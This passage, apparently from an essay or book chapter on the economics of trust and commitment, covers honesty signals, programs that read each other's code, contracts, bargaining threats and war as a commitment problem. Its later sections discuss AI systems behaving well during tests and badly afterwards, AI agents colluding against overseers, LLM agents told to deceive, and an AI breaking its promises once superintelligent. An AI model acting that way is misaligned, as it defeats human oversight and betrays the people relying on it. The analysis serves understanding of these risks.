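Robert Frank offered an answer to both problems in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy keep people honest even when cheating would benefit them, because they would feel bad immediately. These emotions also show in people's faces, voices and posture, which are hard to control at will. People can then pick honest partners for ventures in which nobody could detect cheating.

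Frank didn't expect honest people to replace cheats entirely, because looking for the signs takes effort. Suppose that studying potential partners lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and always reveals an honest one. With the standard payoffs, an honest person who checks gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. One who doesn't check gets an average of 3h, where h is the share of honest people. Checking is worthwhile only while h is below about 0.83. Below that share, honest people check and find each other, leaving cheats to deal only with other cheats. Above it, people stop checking and cheats do better than honest people. The share of honest people therefore tends to settle near 83 per cent.

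### How well people spot cooperators

The evidence on whether people can read these signs is mixed. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022), a review of research on the cues people use, found that people predict cooperation fairly accurately from someone's past behaviour or from the situation, such as how much both sides stand to gain, but much less accurately from personal characteristics. For example, they expect more cooperation from attractive people, although there is no evidence that attractive people cooperate more.

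The review by Rossetti and colleagues also cites an experiment that gives Frank some support. After a short meeting in person, people accurately predicted whether a partner would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they hadn't discussed the game.

The British game show *Golden Balls* provides a test with much more money at stake. Two finalists talked briefly, then each secretly chose to split or steal a prize. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) analysed 143 episodes in which the average prize was about £14,000.

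The odds of splitting were about four times as high for contestants who explicitly promised to split, and about three times as high for those who started laughing during the talk. But neither promises nor laughter had a statistically significant effect on the other contestant's choice, although the effect of promises was close to significant (p = 0.06). Both finalists split in 39 episodes, both stole in 39 and they chose differently in 65, which is about what chance would produce.

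For this game Gauthier's condition is p/q > 2 whatever the share of constrained maximisers, because a contestant facing a stealer gets no more by stealing than by splitting. The episodes don't reveal contestants' dispositions, so they don't give exact values of p and q. But stealers did better, taking home an average of 45 per cent of the prize, compared with 27 per cent for splitters.

Dispositions were also less stable than the theory requires. Before the game, 148 contestants told an interviewer in private whether they would split or steal. Only 70 per cent did what they had said, so even a partner who knew their intentions would often have been wrong about their choices. But Frank's argument is about people who choose their partners, often after longer acquaintance, whereas the finalists had little time to talk and could not refuse to play with each other.

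People are better at judging whether someone is trustworthy when they have a reliable record of even one of that person's earlier choices. In the experiment by Gambetta and Przepiorka, 80 per cent of those who had divided money generously later repaid trust, compared with 28 per cent of those who hadn't. These figures imply that nearly half of the participants who repaid trust had been generous, compared with about 8 per cent of those who didn't repay it.

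Suppose people like these played a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated only with someone who had been generous. Two trustworthy people would both have been generous about 22 per cent of the time, so p/q would be 0.22/0.08, or a little under 3. At that ratio, trustworthiness would be an advantage if half the population were trustworthy, but not if only a tenth were.

When participants could only state what they had done, their claims were much weaker evidence, because 23 of the 35 who claimed to have been generous were lying. Participants who were ungenerous, lied about it and then betrayed their partners had the highest expected payoff.

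### Programs that read each other's code

Someone who lets a computer program make their decision can offer better evidence than a face or a promise by sharing the code, because the program will run as written. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by replacing only their own.

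Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other player's program has identical code and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

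Under exact matching, an extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs defect against each other, even if they would otherwise behave identically. In Gauthier's terms, the test reduces q, the chance of being exploited by a cheat, to zero, but p, the chance of cooperating with another cooperator, is also close to zero unless the players have agreed on exactly the same text.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) described a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

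When FairBot meets a copy of itself, the outcome is less obvious, because each must prove that the other will cooperate, and that depends on the other finding the same kind of proof. Suppose that a proof system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof. The logician Martin Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If this statement has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that FairBot cooperates, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

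FairBot searches for proofs without limit, which no real computer could do. Andrew Critch and colleagues later showed that a version that limits the length of proofs also cooperates with a copy of itself, if the limit is high enough. They called it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The choice of default matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Even though CupodBot cooperates by default, it defects against its own copy, because Löb's theorem lets each copy prove that the other will defect.

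When the two programs meet, DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions. No program can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects. An agent that cooperates by default can therefore do badly even when all agents can read each other's code.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, though it would get more money by defecting against them. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but other programs can rely on it only if they would retaliate against defection.

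A program can also run its opponent's code to find out what the opponent will do. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) avoided this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 0.05, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends, after about 20 levels on average, with one that cooperates immediately. Each level above copies that action, so both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, whereas it would get 3 by cooperating.

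### When the code is only partly visible

All these programs work as intended only if the code a player shows is the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player prefers. They proved that, if players don't randomise, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so in a prisoner's dilemma both sides defect even after showing their code.

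Testing a program from the outside leaves a similar gap, because a program that can detect a test can behave well during tests and badly afterwards. It is even harder to know whether people could verify the disposition of an AI system much more capable than they are.

But partial visibility may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that received imperfect information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if fully informed. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

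When programs needed to be at least 50 per cent confident, full cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14 if the information came from similarities in behaviour, and at 0.07 if it came from similarities in code. At 80 per cent confidence, the behavioural threshold was 0.48, and at 100 per cent both kinds of information had to be complete. Full cooperation occurred in every simulated population at or above the threshold and in none below it. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but high transparency still produced full cooperation under the opposite assumption.

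There were only eight programs, all very simple, so these thresholds are weak evidence of how much anyone needs to know about a real firm or AI system. Duclaux and colleagues also see the result partly as a warning, because AI systems that can read each other may cooperate against the people who asked them to check each other's work.

### Language models as readers

Formal proofs are impractical for most real programs, but language models can try to predict what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent when random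 strings also replaced the names inside the code.

These results came from 2025 models, and newer ones may well read code better. But overall accuracy isn't enough to apply Gauthier's condition, which depends on how many of the mistakes involve taking a cheat for a cooperator. The strategies also came from a public library, whereas a cheat would write its code to mislead the model reading it.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had LLM agents write programs for two games and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to use deception where it helped, and some to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone. The first two groups exploited the third to a moderate degree.

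In a simulation where the more successful types spread, plain payoff maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game on a grid. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. After the first round, agents' programs read their opponents' code much less and relied more on past behaviour. The cooperation in this game may therefore come more from repeated play than from agents being able to read each other's code.

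*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English rather than code. In each round, one strategy controlled an endowment of 60, and a language model read its text and the other player's to decide whether it would share the endowment equally or take it all. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Generous, which always shares, scored 48.1, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.4. Two other models matched the first model's decisions at least 96 per cent of the time.

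The ranking depends heavily on how Glass converted money into points. The scale gave each extra unit of money less value than the one before, so a strategy gained about five times as many points from receiving half the endowment as it lost by giving half away. Scoring the same decisions in plain money puts Selfish third with 570, ahead of Mirror with 540. The winner, with 660, is a strategy that shares with conditional cooperators but takes from those it considers too generous.

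The judge in the tournament applied the same text that it showed to opponents, so no strategy could be misrepresented. The results therefore show how well a disposition does once others can read it, but they don't help the workshop find out whether a seller's description of itself is true.

### Deposits, escrow, audits and contracts

The workshop does not need to know the seller's disposition if it can make cheating unprofitable. The table compares four ways to do this for the machine part, which costs 40 to make, is worth 100 to the workshop and sells for 70. The fees and interest rate are illustrative.

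| Arrangement | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The seller leaves 40 with a third party and loses it if it doesn't deliver | 0.80 an order, at 2 per cent interest for a month |
| Escrow | A third party holds the workshop's 70 until the part arrives | 2.10 an order, at a fee of 3 per cent |
| Audits | An inspector tests one part in five and fines the seller 50 for cheap steel | 3 an order, at 15 per inspection |
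| Enforceable contract | The workshop can sue to get its 70 back | 35 for each lawsuit, plus the cost of drafting |

With a deposit of 40, a seller that keeps the money and makes nothing gets 70 − 40 = 30, no more than it earns from an honest sale. But like the court's fine in the first example, the deposit must be at least as large as a rival customer's offer to stop the seller from selling the part to that rival. An honest seller with no spare cash can't leave a deposit. The third party also needs a way to tell whether the part arrived, since either side might lie.

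Escrow protects the workshop's money but doesn't guarantee delivery. A seller with a rival offer above 70 will still sell to the rival. The workshop then gets its 70 back and loses only the fee. It should therefore order if 30p is more than 2.10, where p is now the chance of delivery. The chance must be above 7 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when the workshop pays in advance. The seller bears more risk than when it is paid in advance, because it must spend 40 on the part before it gets any money.

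Audits can deter poor quality, which the workshop may not notice when the part arrives. If using cheap steel saves the seller 10, a one-in-five chance of a fine of 50 is just enough to deter it. Larger fines would allow fewer inspections, but a seller can't pay more than it has, and larger fines hurt an honest seller more if the inspector makes a mistake.

A contract costs little when both sides keep it, but the threat to sue has to be credible. If the workshop would win 60 per cent of the time, a lawsuit would recover 42 on average, which is more than the 35 it costs to sue and enough to deter a seller that would gain 40 by cheating. If suing cost 50, the workshop wouldn't sue, and a seller that knew this would cheat. Courts can also enforce only what someone can prove to them.

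The better these arrangements work, the less a trustworthy character is worth. Without enforcement, a seller the workshop knows to be trustworthy earns 30, while a known maximiser gets no order and earns nothing. If no rival customer is likely to appear, a maximiser can leave the deposit of 40 and earn 29.20, so being known as trustworthy saves only the 0.80 in interest. In general, being known as trustworthy is worth no more than the cost of the cheapest arrangement that would make a maximiser behave the same way.

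Trustworthiness is still valuable where no such arrangement exists. Suppose cheap steel reduces the part's value to the workshop from 100 to 60, but the damage shows only after years, when nobody can prove the cause. A maximiser will use cheap steel, so the workshop will pay it at most 60, which leaves it a profit of at most 30. If the workshop knew that a seller would use good steel, that seller could charge up to 100 and make a profit of up to 60.

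## Bargaining with reliability, bluffs and threats

Reliable agents get better terms, such as the higher price a seller can charge for its parts when it is known to use good steel, but better terms don't always leave them with more money.

### What reliability does to the terms

Suppose an agent has a venture that will yield 10 if a partner invests 4. The agent promises the partner a return of r and pays it with probability q. The partner joins if q·r is at least 4, so the agent must promise at least 4/q, which is 4.44 if q is 0.9 and 6.67 if q is 0.6.

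The less reliable agent promises 50% more but pays less often, so its average payment is 0.6 × 6.67 = 4, the same as the more reliable agent's, and each agent keeps an average of 6. If a breach only moves money from the partner to the agent, and partners know the true value of q, a more reliable agent earns no more than a less reliable one. Under these conditions, reliability matters only when q falls below 0.4, because the agent would then have to promise more than the venture yields, and nobody would join.

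Breaches usually destroy value as well, for example when a project stops halfway or the two sides spend money on lawyers. Suppose a breach halves the venture's value to the agent, from 10 to 5. The agent then gets 10 − r when it pays and 5 when it doesn't, so its expected gain is q(10 − 4/q) + 5(1 − q), or 1 + 5q.

| Chance that the agent pays | Return it must promise | Gain if breach only moves money | Gain if breach halves the value |
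|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4.44 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.67 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The agent bears the whole loss because the partner insists on an average return of 4 whatever happens.

Partners' mistaken beliefs about the agent's reliability, q, change the result even when a breach destroys no value. If partners believe q is 0.9 when it is 0.6, the agent promises 4.44, pays 2.67 on average and keeps 7.33. If they believe q is 0.6 when it is 0.9, the agent has to promise 6.67, pays 6 on average and keeps only 4.

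Reliability is also worth more when partners are risk-averse. Suppose the 4 is all the partner has, and it values money by its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. It joins only if q√r is at least √4, so the agent must promise at least 4/q². At q = 0.9 the promise is 4.94 and the agent's gain is 5.56. At q = 0.6 the promise would be 11.11, which is more than the venture yields. Risk aversion therefore raises the lowest q at which a deal is possible from 0.4 to 0.63.

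So far q has not depended on the agent's promise, but a maximiser gains more by breaking a bigger promise. Suppose a breach costs the agent between 0 and 15 in lost business, with every amount equally likely, and the agent breaks its promise whenever r is larger than this cost. Then q is 1 − r/15. The partner's average return, r(1 − r/15), peaks at 3.75 when r = 7.5, so no promise can attract an investment of 4, even though the venture would create a gain of 6.

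### Hold-up

A partner that doubts an agent may also invest less. One common reason is what economists call hold-up. Once one side has spent money on something useful only in this relationship, the other can demand better terms, because the first can't get the money back.

Suppose the partner can invest either 4, for a yield of 10, or 8, for a yield of 16. If the agent can reopen the deal after the partner has invested, and neither side can get anything without the other, they may well split the yield equally. The partner would then make 5 − 4 = 1 on the small investment and 8 − 8 = 0 on the large one, so it chooses the small one and the agent gets 5.

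An agent known never to reopen a deal can promise a return of 10 on the large investment. The partner makes 2 and the agent keeps 6. A maximiser would demand 8 once the partner had invested. The partner foresees this and doesn't make the large investment, so the maximiser ends up with 5.

A contract can help, but it can't cover everything that might happen. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economist Oliver Hart helped develop, it therefore matters who owns what. If the partner owns the venture's equipment, the agent has less power to renegotiate the deal, but the partner may then be able to force the agent to accept worse terms.

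### Private information and reservation prices

Two sides that would keep any agreement may still fail to reach one, because neither knows what the other would accept. Suppose a workshop wants to buy a part from a seller. The part's value to the workshop and its cost to the seller are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own number. Both write down a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the workshop's bid is at least the seller's price.

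Each side has a reason to misstate its figure in its own favour. In one equilibrium, the workshop bids two-thirds of its value plus 8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. If the part is worth 80 to the workshop and costs the seller 60 to make, the workshop bids about 62 and the seller asks for 65, so there is no sale and they miss a joint gain of 20.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can avoid all such losses in a case like this if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. Getting both sides to be honest costs money. The workshop has no reason to understate its value if the price it pays depends only on the seller's cost, and the seller has no reason to overstate its cost if the price it receives depends only on the workshop's value. If the value is 80 and the cost is 60, the workshop would pay 60 and the seller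 would receive 80, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 20.

This subsidy averages 16.7 a meeting, which is the entire gain from trade, and any other procedure that completes every worthwhile sale needs at least as much. Without a subsidy, the best the two sides can do is complete only the sales that would create a gain of at least 25, which gets them 84 per cent of the possible gains.

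Each side in a bargain has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If both sides could prove theirs, they would make every worthwhile sale, but if only one side reveals its price, the other can take nearly all the gain. For the machine part that costs 40 and is worth 100, if the workshop admits it would pay up to 100, the seller can ask for 99.

An agent can reliably keep its promises without letting others predict its reservation price. The workshop loses nothing if the seller knows that it will pay what it agrees to, but it may lose up to 60 if the seller knows the most it would agree to pay. A trustworthy agent can decline to state its limit without breaking any agreement.

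### Binding oneself to a price

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. Suppose the workshop signs an enforceable agreement to pay a third party 45 if it pays more than 55 for the part. It would then lose money at any higher price. The seller can sell at 55 and gain 15, or not sell at all. If the seller accepts 55, the workshop gains 45, compared with 30 if they had split the gain equally.

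The commitment only works if the seller knows about it and the workshop can't undo it. If the third party would cancel the agreement for a small fee, the seller can hold out for more.

This argument for hard bargaining doesn't clearly favour the maximiser. A maximiser that merely announces a limit of 55 is bluffing, since it would still gain by paying 70. A workshop known never to break its word can promise its shareholders that it will pay no more than 55, and the seller will believe it without a deposit.

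But the seller can commit too. If it binds itself to accept no less than 85 while the workshop binds itself to pay no more than 55, they lose the whole gain of 60. Suppose each side chooses whether to commit without knowing the other's choice, and the other side commits with probability x. Committing brings 45 if the other side stays flexible and nothing otherwise, or 45(1 − x) on average. Staying flexible brings 15x + 30(1 − x) on average. Committing is better only if x is below one half.

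If sides from a large population meet in this way, the share that commits therefore tends towards half. A quarter of deals then fail, and each side averages 22.5 instead of the 30 it would get if nobody committed. Each side can justify committing, although they would all do better if nobody could commit.

Commitments don't have to conflict. If a seller's cost is 40 and the buyer values the good at 100, two sides that each refuse to accept less than half the gain can agree at once on a price of 70, and neither can push the other below half. But they need to agree on what half is, and that depends on private information. A seller that claims a cost of 60 instead of 40 can present a price of 80 as an equal split.

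### The gain from seeming obstinate

A bargainer that hasn't bound itself can pretend that it has. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled bargainers who each have a small chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding the same share and rejecting anything less. Flexible bargainers imitate the obstinate ones. Once one side reveals that it is flexible, the other only has to wait, so revealing flexibility amounts to giving in. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will concede first.

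Suppose the workshop and the seller are dividing 60 and each demands 42, so a side that concedes gets 18. Each values money 10 per cent less for every month of delay. Waiting a month therefore costs a side about 1.8, but it gains 42 − 18 = 24 if the other side concedes. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side concedes is at least 1.8/24, or 7.5 per cent a month. In equilibrium, both sides concede at this rate.

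The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate at the start, that chance reaches 100 per cent after about 40 months, because any flexible bargainer has conceded by then. If both sides are obstinate, they never agree.

Levin's (2006) teaching notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, contain formulas for working out what flexible bargainers should expect under various assumptions.

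| Assumptions | Seller expects | Workshop expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and both are equally patient | 18 | 18 |
| The seller's chance is 10 per cent and the workshop's is 1 per cent | 39.6 | 18 |
| Each has a 5 per cent chance, but the workshop is twice as impatient | 36.6 | 18 |
| The seller's chance is 5 per cent and the workshop is certainly flexible | 42 | 18 |

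When the two sides are equally strong, they expect a combined 36 out of a possible 60, because they lose the rest to delay. When one side is weaker, it usually gives in immediately. The weaker side expects 18 in every row, the same as it would get by conceding at once, while the stronger side gains a great deal from a small chance of being obstinate.

In the last row, everyone can predict that the agent will accept any offer better than nothing. This is the most serious disadvantage of predictability in this model, and keeping promises afterwards doesn't reduce it. The workshop could avoid it by being known to insist on a fair share, but a reputation for being reasonable would not be enough.

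The gain from posturing is smaller when almost nobody is obstinate. Abreu and Gul showed that delay then disappears and that, if bargainers can imitate many different demands, their shares are inversely proportional to their impatience. A seller half as impatient as the workshop would get 40 of the 60. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which analyses a buyer facing a carpet seller who may or may not be stubborn, points out that a reputation for stubbornness also works only on people who remember it.

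### Risky threats and apparent madness

Threats that would hurt both sides if carried out are hard to believe. Suppose one state demands a concession worth 10 to each side and threatens a war in which each would lose 100. The target doubts that any sane government would lose 100 to gain 10.

Schelling proposed a threat that leaves something to chance. A state could, for instance, move its forces close to the border, where accident or panic might start a war that neither government had chosen. Suppose war would cost each state 100 and the disputed concession is worth 10 to each. If the move creates a 15 per cent chance of war unless the target gives way, holding out costs the target 15 on average, so it does better to concede. The threatening state runs the same risk, so the move is worthwhile only if the target is at least 60 per cent likely to give way. If war were certain to follow a refusal,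 the target would have to be at least 91 per cent likely to give way.

Another answer is to seem mad enough to choose war deliberately. Richard Nixon called this the madman theory and hoped to use it to end the Vietnam War on his terms. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the idea to a 1959 lecture by the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, who described two useful kinds of madness. One is unpredictability, which makes an opponent fear that any action is at least slightly possible. The other is the consistent pursuit of unusual aims, such as total victory at any cost.

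For a threat to work, the target must believe that conceding will make an attack less likely. Schelling observed that a warning to stop or be shot works only if the other side believes it won't be shot if it stops. In the example above, the target should concede only if doing so lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. A leader who would attack with probability 0.2 after a refusal and never after a concession therefore gets the concession. A leader who would attack with probability 0.5 after a refusal and 0.45 after a concession is more likely to attack in either case, but gets nothing because conceding lowers the risk by only 5 points.

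McManus argues that a reputation for madness helps a leader most when it is limited to one issue and the leader otherwise calculates rationally. Such a leader is highly predictable. Occasional rages under provocation may help a little. Leaders who seem extreme on every issue, or who might attack at any time, do worse because conceding to them doesn't secure peace and may leave the target weaker in the next dispute.

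One of McManus's cases is the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. British officials thought Hitler held extreme views, but they gave way partly because they believed, or hoped, that his extremism was limited to uniting Germans in one state. Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March. McManus cautions that other factors also affected the outcome of each case.

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared them with records of military disputes. In the corrected results (McManus, 2020), which cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, those with strong reputations for madness were more likely to become targets than those with none. Leaders with slight reputations also faced a higher risk. The result for strong reputations held in almost every alternative analysis, but it is a correlation, and newspapers may call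 leaders mad because those leaders are already heading for conflict.

The evidence on disputes already under way is weaker. Targets were more likely to respond militarily if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. But only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved such a leader, and the effect vanished when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders whose country had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

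Later experiments were more favourable to the madman theory. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but reduced their support at home, which could cancel those advantages. However, survey respondents may not react as governments do.

President Trump's 2025 tariffs provide evidence both for and against making unpredictable threats. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* notes that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers. But Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before striking a single deal. He then cut those on China from 145 to 30 per cent without any specific, substantive concession in return, so other governments could see that he cared about the costs.

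Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, accept that Britain made concessions but attribute them to American economic strength. They add that Canada has little reason to give way, because Trump reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself. Economic strength seems to explain the British concessions better than unpredictability does, although nobody can observe how the same talks would have gone under a steadier president.

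### Threats against a predictable agent

Suppose a rival threatens to run a hostile advertising campaign against an agent unless the agent hands over $9. The campaign would do $10 of damage to the agent, and it would cost the rival $3 and bring it no benefit. A maximiser that believes the threat will hand over the $9, because that is less than the $10 it would otherwise lose. Anyone who can predict this can make the same demand.

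If the rival has bound itself to run the campaign after a refusal, and the agent gives in with probability y, the threat earns the rival 9y − 3(1 − y) on average, which is positive whenever y is above 0.25. Being unpredictable is therefore poor protection, since a rival still gains on average by threatening an agent that gives in half the time. If the agent predictably refuses, the rival loses 3 by making the threat.

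A policy of refusing threats can therefore spare an agent from receiving them. Only a bounded agent can keep to this policy, because in each single case it would lose less by paying than by refusing. The rival also has to know of the policy before making the threat. Suppose an agent known to pay receives ten such threats a year and loses 90. If it were known to refuse, and three rivals carried out their threats anyway because they hadn't heard of the policy or didn't believe it, it would lose 30.

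A policy of refusing to give in to threats fails against a rival that has already committed to carrying out its threat, or that wants to make an example of somebody. The agent then loses 10 and the rival loses 3, so when both sides commit, both can end up worse off than if they had made no deal. The agent also has to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. A customer who will buy elsewhere unless the price falls is protecting their own interests, and a seller that refuses to respond loses the sale.

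*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to limit the damage from threats that are carried out, without harming the party that makes them. A person who hands decisions to an AI agent gives it a surrogate goal, an extra aim meant to attract threats. For example, the agent might care as much about a rival burning money as about the rival spending the same money on hostile advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn 3 instead of running the campaign, with the same chance of getting the 9 it demands. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the person the agent acts for loses nothing.

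The owner still loses whatever the agent concedes, and the rival gains nothing by switching to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could be slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but they tested a simpler version in which the agent is meant to treat both threats alike.

The study compared four methods on 101 scenarios. Two worked much better than simply instructing the model. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was to have it identify a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation, with each step in a separate context. The second method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

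The experiments tested how agents respond to threats, but not whether rivals would choose the harmless kind. A rival will choose it only if it believes the agent really cares about the burnt money.

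## Agreements between parties whose power is changing

In the bargains described so far, each side is about as strong after the deal as before it. A side that is growing stronger may sincerely agree to terms that it will later have no reason to keep. Suppose a new seller can't afford the machine it needs to make a part for a workshop. The workshop buys it the machine, and in return the seller promises to charge the workshop 50 a part permanently, instead of the usual 70. At 50 the seller earns 10 a part, which is better than nothing while the workshop is its only customer. Once other customers will buy everything it makes at 70, it gives up 20 in profit on each part it sells to the workshop, so a maximiser breaks its promise. The workshop can't punish it by ordering elsewhere, because the seller would then sell those parts to customers who pay more.

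A workshop that foresees this won't pay for the machine. A state that is becoming weaker relative to a rival can take the more dangerous option of fighting while it is still the stronger side.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when both would do better to divide what they are disputing and avoid the losses of a war. One reason is private information, which can also stop a buyer and seller from agreeing on a price. Another is what he called a commitment problem, in which some terms would suit both sides but at least one side can't be relied on to keep them.

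Suppose a strong state and a rising one must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. The strong state would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year.

| | Strong state expects | Rising state expects |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 150 | 30 |
| War next year, counting only that year | 10 | 70 |
| Peace, with 80 a year for the strong state | 160 | 40 |

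Both states prefer the peaceful split to a war this year. But next year the rising state could expect 70 by fighting, so it would reject the 20 it gets under the split and insist on at least 70. That leaves at most 30 for the strong state. Even if the rising state gives up all 100 this year, the strong state can expect no more than 130 from peace, so it attacks now for 150.

The rising state also loses, because its freedom to demand more later makes it a bad partner today. It gets 30 from the war, but would get 40 if its rival knew it would keep its word.

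Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown in general. Peace fails when the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows by more than a war would destroy. In the example, that amount grows by 40, from 30 to 70, while a war destroys only 20. If the strong state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the rising state could secure 40 next year, an increase of 10, and the two could still reach a deal. Slow changes in power therefore do less harm, because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go.

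### The argument that AIs won't keep their promises

People might face an extreme version of this problem with an AI that is becoming more capable. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that doesn't care what people want but is still weak enough for them to shut down. The AI promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, it will spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

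Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably won't have anything like human honour. In their view, people keep some promises that no longer benefit them because evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct that works only when reputation is at stake. Training shapes an AI differently, and they don't expect it to produce the same general dislike. Human honour also tends to fail when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

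They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they doubt that these AIs would still do so once they became superintelligent, and point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. This forecast rests on analogies, and tests on weaker systems can't settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Its reason to be honest would have to come from the period before the deal, while people were still deciding whether to let it grow. If people could recognise a deal-breaker and would never let one grow, an AI that wanted to grow would have to be a deal-keeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't tell the difference, and they use a used-car sale as an illustration. A working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth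 nothing, and a salesman who says his car works wants $8,000 for it. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80 per cent. Some salesmen are always honest and some never are, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the most realistic one sells working cars to mechanics and broken ones to people who can't tell.

A good enough mechanic can keep a maximising car salesman honest. Suppose he charges $8,000 for a car, and a working one costs him $6,000 while a broken one costs him nothing. He makes $2,000 by selling a working car and $8,000 by selling a broken one if the buyer doesn't notice. If the buyer's mechanic spots three out of four broken cars, he does at least as well by being honest. Similarly, FairBot reads other programs' code, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

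An AI that has promised people a share s of everything gets 1 − s if it keeps the promise. If it plans to break the promise, it gets everything if the plan goes undetected, and nothing if people detect the plan and shut the AI down. If they would detect it with probability d, the plan is worth 1 − d on average. The AI therefore does at least as well by keeping the promise if d is at least s, so to secure a share of 1 per cent, people would need to catch only one deal-breaker in a hundred. But if their test rejected deal-keepers just as often, the AI would gain nothing by planning to keep the deal.

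The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on people's tests being worthless, and Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think they would be. An AI could offer tools for reading its own mind, but people couldn't tell whether the tools worked. A less capable AI might be wrong about what it would want later. Even an accurate reading of its present intentions wouldn't be enough, because people would have to predict what the superintelligence would decide.

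Their argument also assumes that once the AI has grown more powerful, it needs nothing from people, no court or rival power can penalise it for a breach, and any value it places on promises disappears or changes into something useless to people. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the AI may have a reason to keep its promises.

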